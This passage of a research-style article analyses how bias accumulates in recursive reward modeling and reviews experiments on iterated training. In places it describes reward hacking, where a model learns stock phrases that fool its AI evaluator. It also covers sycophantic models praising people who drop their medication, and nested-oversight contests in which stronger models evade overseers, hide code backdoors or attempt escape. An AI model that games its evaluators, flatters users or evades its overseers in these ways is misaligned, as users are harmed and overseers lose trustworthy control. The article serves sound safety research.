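Multiplying both sides by k gives k·dₖ = (k − 1)·dₖ₋₁ + kb. So the quantity k·dₖ grows by b at the first level, 2b at the second, 3b at the third, and so on. Its total after k levels is b·k(k + 1)/2, and dividing by k gives

dₖ = b(k + 1)/2.

With b = 0.02, drift is 0.11 after ten levels, which is less than the 0.13 for a constant carry-over of 0.9. It overtakes that case at level 15, reaches 0.20 at level 19 and keeps rising without bound, even though the user still has some influence at every level.

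Guaranteeing the user a minimum share of every verdict would restore a limit on drift. If each level adds drift b and the user's share never falls below c, total drift stays below b/c. To keep drift under 0.05 when each level adds 0.02, the user would need a share of at least 40%. That is demanding, but the user's share of the verdict can be much larger than their share of the work. A user who spends an hour checking the one claim on which a verdict depends may do 1% of the work and still largely decide the result.

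### Shared bias and independent errors

So far the bias has had the same direction at every level. Independent errors that are equally likely to go in either direction partly cancel. Suppose nothing fades, so s = 1. After 25 levels, a constant bias of 0.02 produces a drift of 25 × 0.02 = 0.50. Independent errors of typical size 0.02 produce a drift of typical size only √25 × 0.02 = 0.10, because the variances (the squares of the typical sizes) add up, rather than the typical sizes themselves.

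Even a weak correlation between the errors removes much of this advantage. If the errors at any two levels have a correlation of ρ, the typical drift after n levels is √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)) times the typical error. A correlation of 0.1 raises the typical drift after 25 levels from 0.10 to 0.18, and a correlation of 0.39 raises it to 0.32.

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured the extent to which AI models make mistakes on the same questions. Kohli compared different models at one time, not successive levels of a recursion, so the figure is only a rough guide. Models at successive levels might be more alike, because one company would probably train them all on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture,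 and between models that were individually more accurate. Stronger models at later levels could therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

Training can also turn random errors into a one-sided bias. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyzed systems that produce K candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. A high score can come from real quality or from a judge's error in the answer's favor, so the winner's score tends to be too high. If errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the average overstatement is at most √(2 ln K) times their typical size. For 100 candidates, that limit is about three times. A reward model whose errors average to zero across all answers can therefore still add a positive b once training searches for high scores.

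### Testing the induction argument

The induction argument requires drift to stay within one fixed bound, D, at every level. If the previous agent has a drift of at most D, the next has at most sD + b. This stays within D only when

b ≤ (1 − s)D.

If s = 0.9 and b = 0.02, a drift bound of 0.20 carries over from each agent to its successor, since 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.20. A bound of 0.10 fails, because an agent with a drift of 0.10 would produce a successor with a drift of 0.11. If s = 1, no bound carries over for any positive b.

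Drift can become large even if each level adds only a little. Induction from this weaker premise proves only that drift after k levels is at most k times b, which sets no limit for a recursion of unlimited length. For example, when s = 1 and each level adds 0.02, half of all verdicts are wrong after 25 levels.

A short recursion may not need distortions to fade. With b = 0.02, the distortions from the five levels that Leike thought might be enough for many tasks add up to 0.10 even if none of them fade. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of reasoning. To keep the total chance of failure below δ over L steps, it is enough to keep the chance at each step below δ/L. The steps don't have to be independent, but the limit has to hold in every situation the chain actually reaches. For a recursion, this means testing the last assistant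 with the outputs and partly distorted judgments it will face, since good results on clean examples might not carry over.

Unlimited depth would also be safe if the new bias shrank quickly enough. With s = 1, if the new bias started at 0.02 and halved at each level, the total would never exceed 0.04. But later levels handle harder tasks, so b is more likely to rise than fall.

Even if the condition holds, someone has to establish that it does. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan with the same inductive structure, in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. They argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, so the evidence could be convincing and wrong. In their example, ten papers suggest that the next agent isn't secretly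 pursuing a goal of its own, but all rest on the same unproven assumption, so counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence would make the developer far too confident. They doubt that existing forms of recursive reward modeling can handle this, because the method has no good way to combine correlated evidence. They offer an argument rather than measurements, but they identify a premise that the induction needs and that a developer may be unable to check.

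### Ensembles and agents that look for mistakes

In the model, the two remedies that Leike and colleagues suggested can help by lowering s, lowering b or making errors less correlated.

An ensemble averages the scores of several judges. Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J judges, σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), where σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. As J grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρσ².

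Kohli's measurements suggest that the second term is large. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. By a version of the same formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), their nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. Averaging nine such judges would reduce the typical error by about a third, and averaging any number would reduce it by at most 37%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for nine comparable judges voting independently. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes.

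Kohli and Li and colleagues treated the majority opinion of human annotators as the right answer. The sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Legal questions with set answers showed a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

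Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some error patterns. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training) than when they differed only in the later fine-tuning. An ensemble thus lowers the part of b that its members don't share, but it doesn't reduce inherited drift if all its members learned from the same distorted judgments.

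A few independent checks may limit distortion better than many similar judges. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics with a reward based on whether an AI evaluator judged its answers correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned stock phrases that made the evaluator accept wrong answers. Accuracy also collapsed with an ensemble of four evaluators. When the evaluator was given the true answer for 1% of the training prompts, accuracy declined only slightly.

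The drift model would not predict this, because a 1% share for an independent standard gives a limit of 100 times b, which is too high to matter in practice. A likely explanation is that the trained model used the same trick on every question, so a check on any question could penalize it. A distortion that affected only questions nobody could check would not be penalized. True answers can be inserted for school mathematics but not for novels, although a few very careful unaided human readings might serve the same purpose.

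How much agents that look for mistakes help depends on whether they find inherited mistakes or only new ones. Suppose s = 1 and b = 0.02, and a checker removes 20% of all the distortion at each level, including what earlier levels passed on. Drift reaches 0.07 after ten levels and never exceeds 0.08. If the checker removes 20% of each level's new bias but accepts the inherited part as correct, drift reaches 0.16 after ten levels and keeps growing without limit. Over many levels, a weak checker with an independent standard therefore limits drift better than a strong one that accepts inherited drift as correct.

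Leike and colleagues describe agents that would search for weaknesses in the reward model. The user would review each failure the agents find and add it to the training data. The researchers warn that this could require an impractical amount of data. The method would also help only with failures that the user recognizes, and an assistant that has distorted the user's standard could make a failure look acceptable.

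### When one failure ruins the rest

In a drift model, a slightly distorted assistant gives slightly distorted help, but some failures are all-or-nothing. If an assistant deliberately hides a dangerous flaw and the user approves the next system, later judgments may be worthless. The process then works only if every level succeeds, and if the levels are independent, their chances of success multiply. Ten levels that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance that all ten succeed, each level would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

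If the levels tend to succeed or fail together, the overall chance of success is higher than the product of their individual chances. If all ten fail on the same occasions, the recursion succeeds 95% of the time. So a shared weakness makes an all-or-nothing chain more likely to succeed, even though it speeds up drift in the gradual model. The overall chance can fall below the product if passing one level makes failure at the next more likely.

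Repeating the work at each level and voting on the answer can make that level more reliable. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that voting over independent attempts can control the total chance of failure in a long chain, provided the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If each attempt has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving the wrong one, about 265 votes per step keep the total chance of failure below 5% over ten steps, and about 495 do so over a thousand. But if a shared misconception makes a wrong answer the most likely one, extra votes make it more likely that the wrong answer wins.

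### Nested oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the all-or-nothing approach to estimate how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. At each step, the stronger model tries to defeat its overseer, which does not happen in ordinary drift.

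They describe ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. An overseer with rating G defeats a system with rating H with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Each model has a general rating and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight, which can rise at different rates as general ability increases. An overseer has a 50% chance of winning a step if its oversight rating equals the other model's evasion rating, and about a 9% chance if it is 400 points lower. A chain of n steps succeeds only if the overseer wins every step, so the chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of winning that step.

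More steps make the gap at each step smaller, which improves every factor in the product, but they also add factors. When both roles gain equally from general ability, the formula simplifies. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, and let L be the overseer's advantage when the two sides have equal general ability. Then

p(n) = (1 + 10^((Δ/n − L)/400))⁻ⁿ.

For example, let Δ be 800 points and L be 600. A single step succeeds 24% of the time, two steps 58%, four steps 68% and ten steps 61%. Without the overseer's advantage, one step would succeed 1.0% of the time and two steps 0.8%, so dividing the gap would make things worse. Smaller steps help only when the task favors the overseer enough. Engels and colleagues also found that if overseers gain more from general ability than the systems they oversee, more steps become worthwhile as the gap grows.

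They fitted these ratings to four kinds of contest between language models and estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each:

| Contest | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate before an AI judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

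The 51.7% figure for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The lower percentages for the other three contests are hard to compare with it, because random play almost never wins those contests.

The estimates for a 400-point gap also assume that the fitted lines continue past the strongest or weakest model tested, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may fall on different lines.

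Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors. They also treated every system that passes a step as fully trustworthy, so their calculation leaves out gradual drift. An overseer could win all ten contests and still pass on a bias of 0.02 each time, which would add up to between 0.04 and 0.20, depending on how much of it the next level kept.

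## What happened when models were trained over several rounds

Nobody has measured carry-over or added bias in a full recursion, but several teams have tracked a trait, a value or an error across multiple rounds of training. Most of these experiments leave out the user. The experiment most like the 2018 proposal dates from 2021, and its raters never checked the higher levels against the original text during training.

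### Copying the previous model's answers

The simplest loop has no judge. Each model learns to imitate text that its predecessor wrote. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran this loop to see whether a trait would grow along the way. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

The researchers first trained a model on a few examples of one of seven traits. These included sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, bad advice of the kind that makes a model broadly misaligned, and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". The model then answered everyday questions about work, health and life, and its answers became the training data for the next model. Every new model started from the same initial model, so a trait could pass forward only through the text. An AI grader scored each model's answers to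 12 test questions for the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

The trait usually faded or stayed at the same level. Whether it grew depended on small details of the setup. It grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

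Using more data in each cycle made traits last but did not strengthen them. A mystical, effusive tone that Roe and colleagues called "bliss" stayed roughly constant when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 answers, and it lasted at least 20 cycles in a longer test. They find this encouraging because it means a new generation would at worst show a trait about as strongly as the last one.

The result is less comforting for a recursion with a user in it. If each model had kept 90% of its predecessor's trait, only 12% would have been left after 20 cycles, and at 95%, only 36%. A trait that holds roughly steady for that long implies a carry-over close to 1. Nothing in this loop pushed the trait in either direction, so no added bias could accumulate. But under the drift rule, a carry-over close to 1 means that any steady push accumulates almost in full.

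The team also had models write free-form documents, to simulate a future in which new models learn from web text that older ones produced. They tested three traits on four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Of 270 trials, 12 (about 4%) showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia's shares and two for misalignment. This rate is not an estimate of how often real training runs would amplify a trait, because the trials swept through small datasets, and small changes in the amount of data could change the outcome.

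Roe and colleagues reran cases from the question-and-answer version with new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in sampling and training) to see how repeatable the growth was. When they kept the original first model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait again, with rates ranging from none of 20 for lucky to 20 of 30 for hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, only 1 of 170 reruns amplified the trait.

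The last figure probably makes amplification look more fragile than it is. For hopelessness, increasing the starting examples from 14 to 16 raised the first model from the lowest of the team's five thresholds for the trait to the middle one. A retrained first model therefore often had hardly any of the trait to amplify. Those reruns mostly show that the trait was hard to install at exactly the same strength twice.

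When a trait grew over the rounds, it usually ruined the text. Models with the "lucky" trait ended up writing strings of emoji, and those with the "hopeless" trait repeated apologies. Anyone reading such answers would notice the problem, which gives some protection. But models that grew more sycophantic still wrote fluently, and they praised people who planned to stop their medication or replace surgery with essential oils. Human raters are more likely to reward sycophancy than any of the other six traits, so recursive reward modeling may have the least protection against the trait that most requires it.

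### Preferring the newer model's answers

Roe and colleagues got much more reliable growth from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In every pair, the chosen answer came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected one from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newer version. Each cycle also continued from the previous model's weights (its learned numbers).

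With 80 or more pairs per cycle, the lucky trait grew in every run of the main test. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment barely at all. The grader still rated most of the lucky and bliss answers as coherent, although their sentences got much shorter. The team considers this the most worrying setup it tried, because a model can become noticeably more biased while still seeming to work.

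Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly stopped the trait from growing. The exception was training on a large set of pairs with a constant learning rate, and even then the trait stopped rising after the second cycle.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters which model each round starts from. Suppose the first trained model scores 10 points above the initial model, and preference training moves a model by 30% of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If each later round restarts from the initial model, the next model scores 3 points above it and the one after that scores 0.9 points above it. If each round continues from the previous model, the same 3 points are added to the existing 10, giving 13 and then 16.9, because each round widens the gap that drives the next. This second case corresponds to a factor above 1 in the drift model. The percentage is only an illustration,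 because real preference training can overshoot the answers it learns from. Some restarted runs also held their level instead of declining as calculated here.

The team found no significant amplification when they kept training one model on its own documents without restarts. Amplification required both a model that kept the results of earlier training and a repeated preference in one direction.

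The setup has an obvious weakness as a test of human judgment, because nobody compared the answers and the preference for the newer model was assumed throughout. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. In recursive reward modeling, though, users would judge the new answers with help from the model that already has the trait, so they might take longer to object, and this experiment can't measure how much longer.

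Restarting from a clean base would also have less effect in a recursion than it did here. It removes what the weights have stored, but the previous assistant would still write the summaries and critiques that the user reads, so its bias could enter the next model through the user's verdicts.

### Letting a judge choose the training data

In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher trained models on answers chosen by a judge and tried to predict how far those choices would shift the models. The test models were versions of Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B that favored risky gambles or insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge, usually another model, compared each answer with an alternative, and the two answers it ranked highest became training data. The researcher then measured the trait again on other prompts. For risk-taking, the measure was the share of answers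 that chose the gamble.

The prediction uses two quantities. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, or roughly how much they differ from one another. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value, from −1 to 1. The rule is

expected shift = spread × agreement,

where the shift is the difference between the average of the answers the judge keeps and the average of all six. Biologists use similar reasoning to predict how selective breeding will change a population.

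For example, suppose the answers to a prompt have a spread of 0.4 on a risk-taking scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's preferences correlate at 0.5 with risk-taking. The rule predicts that the chosen answers will score 0.2 higher than the average. If all six answers are equally risky, or if the judge's choices are uncorrelated with risk, it predicts no shift.

The formula needs no extra constant because the judge kept the best two of six answers. If scores follow a bell curve, those two average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1. Keeping only the best of six would raise the factor to about 1.27, and keeping the best of a hundred would raise it to about 2.5. A developer who selects more strictly therefore gets a larger shift from the same judge.

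Spread also explains why a value might stop moving. As a model's answers become more alike, the judge has less to select from. The spread is 0.5 when half of the answers choose the gamble, 0.3 when 90% do, and 0.1 when 99% do. Consistent with this, the values in the runs moved mostly in the first few rounds and then leveled off.

A judge can spread a value without favoring it. In the alignment tampering experiment, GPT-4.1 kept choosing answers that mentioned "AI" because those answers were better in other ways. Agreement would have been positive there because it measures the overall correlation.

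The forecasts did fairly well. Over 340 rounds, assuming that the model would move to the average of the chosen answers gave a mean error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, while assuming no change gave 0.128. Over 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for about 80% of the variance in how far the chosen answers differed from the rest. Predicting where a run would end from first-round measurements alone gave a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. A forecast of no change is easy to beat in runs designed to produce change, but an error of 0.118 is small enough to be useful.

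Adding random noise at each step also produced a range of likely final values. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide.

The forecast failed for one set of runs. The runs differed only in their random seed, but the value rose in some and fell in others. This happened because agreement, the correlation between a judge's preferences and the value, changed after the first round. Agreement depends on which answers the judge sees, and training kept changing those answers. These changes in agreement also caused most of the remaining forecast error.

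That matters a good deal for recursive reward modeling, where each new assistant also changes what the user sees of the answers. If an assistant favors long novels and writes warmer summaries of them, the user's verdicts will correlate more with length than they did a level earlier. Agreement would then rise with the bias rather than vary by chance. This experiment had no human users or assisted judgments, so its method could be used to measure that effect, but its results don't estimate it.

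The researcher also changed each quantity on purpose. Mixing in answers from the original model restored some spread to a nearly uniform set, and the judge could then move a value that had been stuck. Replacing the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer reversed a run that had climbed close to the maximum. Each was a single trial on small models over few rounds.

### Relearning a standard that stays fixed

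Repeated rounds can also remove errors if the standard used for labeling stays the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines this for overoptimization, where a system raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model while its real quality falls.

Each of the four rounds followed the usual procedure. A small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model chose between them in place of human labelers. A small reward model learned from those choices, and the language model then trained on the small reward model's scores. The next round began with new answers from the latest language model. If that model had found a trick for raising its score, the trick would show up in the new pairs, and the larger reward model could choose against it.

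After a single round, the model's true score (from the large reward model) dropped below zero once training had moved the model far from its starting point. With further rounds and a restart each time, the score stayed above zero at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Every version tested still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

The versions differed in what they carried over from one round to the next. Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Training on only the newest labels worked less well, and a mixed sample of the same size did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. By the fourth round, the full dataset was four times as large as the other two, so its advantage may come mainly from the amount of data.

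Combining the old reward models helped less than pooling the data. With the smallest reward models, averaging the scores of all those trained so far was little better than using only the latest one. With reward models about twice the size, both averaging and the more cautious method of using the lowest score came close to the result for pooled data by the fourth round.

Restarting the language model each round made a large difference. Runs that restarted improved from round to round. Runs that drew their labels in the same way but continued from the previous model overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that began each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover. Wolf and colleagues point out that restarting also limits how much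 a model can gain from continued training.

In this experiment, restarting removed learned tricks and restored the variety of answers that long training had reduced. In Roe and colleagues' work, restarting removed an accumulated trait. The two results come from different training methods and support each other reasonably well.

But the large reward model supplied every label and never changed. In the drift model, this means zero carry-over at the judging step, because each round's labels came directly from the original standard, no matter how bad the previous system had become. The experiment is good evidence that fresh labels from an undistorted judge can repair a reward model. It does not test whether the judge's own standard would drift, and Wolf and colleagues note that the rounds are not guaranteed to converge even with a fixed standard.

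### Chains of teachers and students

A harsher test removes the outside judge and trains each model on the previous model's labels. Burns and colleagues (2023) did this with models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model labeled examples for a larger one, which learned from them and then labeled examples for a still larger one. The team knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

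The student was a strong model trained on a weak teacher's labels. Its success was measured by how much it closed the accuracy gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that is right 70% of the time has closed half the gap.

On chess puzzles, a chain of three steps worked better than one big step, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, the chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences between chatbot answers. That last task is the closest to reward modeling, and a single step usually closed only about 10% of the gap there.

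The students inherited errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, but larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This suggests that a mistake is less likely to survive if the next model can recognize it. That is somewhat reassuring for mistakes about chess, but even a capable model may have no way to recognize a distortion of what the user wants.

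A 2026 successor shows how much depends on filtering the labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate from a teacher's internal activity whether a given answer was right. Students then learned only from the answers it trusted most. The chain ran from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters up to one with 14 billion, and the team measured how often the last model found the best move in a chess puzzle:

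| Training of the largest model | Best move found |
|---|---|
| Smallest teacher, one step, no filter | 38.1% |
| Chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| Correct answers | 40.0% |
| Smallest teacher, one step, filter | 44.1% |
| Chain, filter | 48.2% |

The chain gained 1 point over a single step without the filter and about 4 points with it. The smallest teacher found the best move in only 6.9% of puzzles, but about 95% of the answers the filter kept were correct.

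Filtered labels outperformed correct ones mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles from the one-step version but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the largest model scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The filter favored easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because random puzzles of matching difficulty did not help the largest model.

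The filter was trained on puzzles with known answers, so it brought an independent standard into each step. It worked less well on tasks with a different format. Recursive reward modeling changes the task at every level, from finding passages to summarizing a plot to writing a novel, so a filter trained at one level might not be reliable at the next. For novels, someone would first have to supply an equivalent of the known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that such a filter could also amplify the teacher's existing biases.

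### Judging whole books through summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) divided each book into about 200 short passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, usually three levels above the passages. At each level, people compared pairs of summaries, and the team used these comparisons to train a reward model.

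The team describes the method as a form of recursive reward modeling, if the lower-level summaries count as help for the person judging the higher-level ones. The method saved a lot of work, because reading and summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. Reading took more than 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took at least another hour.

For the final evaluation, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. The model's average rating was still well below that of summaries written by people.

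Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a character is asked for "their hand", and the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only the short passage and reported a proposal of marriage, so the level above received an engagement as fact.

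Raters at the higher levels could not have caught such an error, because their instructions were to compare each summary only with the text directly below it. A summary that faithfully repeated the false engagement deserved full marks. The people who rated whole-book summaries, however, had read the book. Scores may therefore have dropped partly because raters were now judging faithfulness to the book rather than to the model's own summaries. This is close to the difference between an assisted judgment and a fully informed one. But summarizing a whole book is also harder, and nobody separated the two effects.

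Raters also agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This disagreement is mostly noise, which is less dangerous over many levels than a shared bias, but it leaves the reward model with less to learn from.

More training at the higher levels didn't solve the problem. A model trained only on the first section of each book did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team had no good explanation and could not rule out a programming error. But further training on the lowest level generally improved the ratings one level up.

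The project also ran into a small case of a growing trait that no one had planted, which makes it a useful addition to the controlled experiments. When the team considered continuing from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, they found that such models lost variety. At one point, theirs strongly favored summaries that opened with a character's name and the word "reflects". They restarted instead from the latest model trained on human-written examples.

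Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the book when a summary was confusing might have reduced the accumulated errors. They left this for later because it would have made the raters' work harder and their models could process only about 1,500 words at a time. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tried a similar idea, but gave the model access to the source instead of the raters. They observe that repeated merging can amplify facts a model has invented. Llama 3.1 models that also used relevant parts of the source consistently wrote better summaries of legal and narrative texts than models that merged summaries alone. This work had no human raters in a training loop, but it supports the idea that each level should have some access to the original.

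In Wen and colleagues' study of recursive critiques, people also judged at more than one level, but no model was trained on their judgments. On school mathematics with the smaller model, people were right 53% of the time when they judged answers of which 46% were correct. They were right 56% of the time when they judged the AI's critiques, about 9 points more often than the critiques themselves. So people added some accuracy at both levels, as the drift model assumes. The experiments without users can't show this.

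People also worked as fast or faster at higher levels. On an English test with the larger model, the average time fell from 22 minutes for answering to 15 minutes for judging critiques. In mathematics with the same model, people's confidence rating rose from 2.19 to 3.63 as they went up the levels. Some of the increase may be justified, since judging an answer can be easier than finding one, but higher confidence alone doesn't show that people were judging better.

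### When inherited bias persisted, faded or grew

In these experiments, drift depended more on whether training kept pushing in the same direction than on the number of rounds. Traits that models merely copied persisted when there was plenty of data and often faded when there was little. A reward model's errors shrank when an unchanged judge supplied labels in every round. Traits grew reliably when training kept favoring the newer model's answers and each model started from the last one's weights.

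Recursive reward modeling could supply both of those ingredients without anyone intending it. A user who leans toward the assistant's view provides the push, and the next assistant preserves the result. The experiments differ in how they let a bias travel, and none includes that route in full:

| Experiment | Source of the verdicts | How a bias could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | None, or a built-in preference for newer answers | Generated text, and old weights unless restarted |
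| Selection by a judge | AI judges or a fixed rule | The chosen answers |
| Wolf and colleagues | One fixed reward model | Old labels and reward models, and old weights unless restarted |
| Burns and colleagues; Uzunoğlu and colleagues | The previous model | Its labels |
| Wu and colleagues | People reading model-written summaries | The summaries themselves |

The missing experiment would have real users judge a new system at each of several levels with an assistant's help. In some runs the assistant would be the system they had just trained, while other runs would keep the first assistant throughout. If drift grew only in the runs that updated the assistant, inherited bias would be the likely cause. Resetting the weights in half of the runs would show how much of the bias is passed on through the users' judgments alone.

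Such a test would need roughly 1,900 independent verdicts from each of the two final models. Under the drift model, with an added bias of 0.02, five levels would shift about 4 in 100 verdicts if the carry-over is 0.5 and about 8 if it is 0.9, and a sample of that size would give an 80% chance of telling these apart. The test would also need several complete runs of each kind, because some of the judge-selected runs moved in opposite directions when only the random seed differed.

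The careful unaided readings would take a lot of time but would be feasible. Two readers per book, at 13 hours each, spent at least 1,000 hours reading and summarizing the 40 books in the 2021 evaluation. Readers who already know those books could rate summaries from every level of a new recursion without rereading the books.

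## Telling drift from improvement in a running recursion

Suppose a user approves a code change, then rejects it after reading an AI assistant's review. The user's judgment has improved if the review exposed a real bug, but it has drifted if the review made a harmless style choice sound dangerous, and the stored data look the same in both cases.

Counting how often evaluators change their verdicts measures the assistant's influence but doesn't show whether that influence is good. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of faces looked more happy or sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in 32.72% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. The researchers knew this AI was biased, but a team running a recursion would see similar switching and have to find out what caused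 it.

### A worked example from code review

In a hypothetical set of 100 code changes, 40 contain a serious bug. Experts with plenty of time reject exactly those 40. The user, working alone, rejects 18 of the buggy changes and 2 sound ones, and so agrees with the experts on 76 of the 100.

With a helpful assistant, the user keeps those rejections and rejects 16 more changes, 15 of them buggy and 1 sound. With a slanted assistant, the user also rejects 16 more changes, but only 1 is buggy and the other 15 are sound changes written in a style the assistant marks down.

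| Verdicts | Agreement with unaided user | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 100 | 76 |
| With the helpful assistant | 84 | 90 |
| With the slanted assistant | 84 | 62 |

A team that compared assisted verdicts only with unaided ones could not tell the two assistants apart.

Approval rates can mislead in the same way. After the flawed reward training that Wen and colleagues studied, programmers approved the model's code 14.3 percentage points more often, but the share of their verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Only an outside check, in this case a full set of software tests, could reveal the increase in errors.

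Even the helpful assistant caused one sound change to be rejected. If every later assistant objects to the same kind of change, drift can build up in verdicts on those changes while overall agreement with the experts rises. Counting corrected and spoiled verdicts separately helps detect this. *Phantom Gains* (2026) separately counts the problems that models gain and lose when trained repeatedly on their own output. With one method, accuracy hardly moved between the first and second rounds (59.0% and 59.1%), while the number of problems the model had learned to solve since the start rose from 83 to 123 and the number it had lost rose from 48 to 98.

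The experts also need to review the whole code change. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers adopted 89% of the issues an AI review raised, and they focused on the code it flagged. An expert who only checked whether those issues were real would not find any bugs the developers had missed elsewhere.

### Unaided judgments on a held-out set

The easiest check is to set aside some tasks before the recursion starts, keep them out of training and out of choosing between versions, and have people judge them without help at every level. If the newest system's standard moves away from the unaided verdicts, experts may still have to decide whether the change is an improvement. The check covers only tasks that people can judge alone, so it would miss, for example, a distortion that appears only in 800-page manuscripts.

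Working with a biased AI may also bias the user's own judgment, making the user a less reliable baseline. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task repeated its errors after the help stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings reduce this effect. Participants classified fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, which is easy to do unaided. They judged 60 samples with a biased AI and then 25 alone. The warnings reduced the bias people picked up, but in the third experiment those who had worked with the AI still made more errors than a group that never had. A recursion therefore needs some judges who have never used its assistants.

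Standards can also move without an assistant. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The models in the analysis stayed the same, but the share of votes that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. If each level of a recursion took three months, the share would rise by about 5 points per level with no change in any system.

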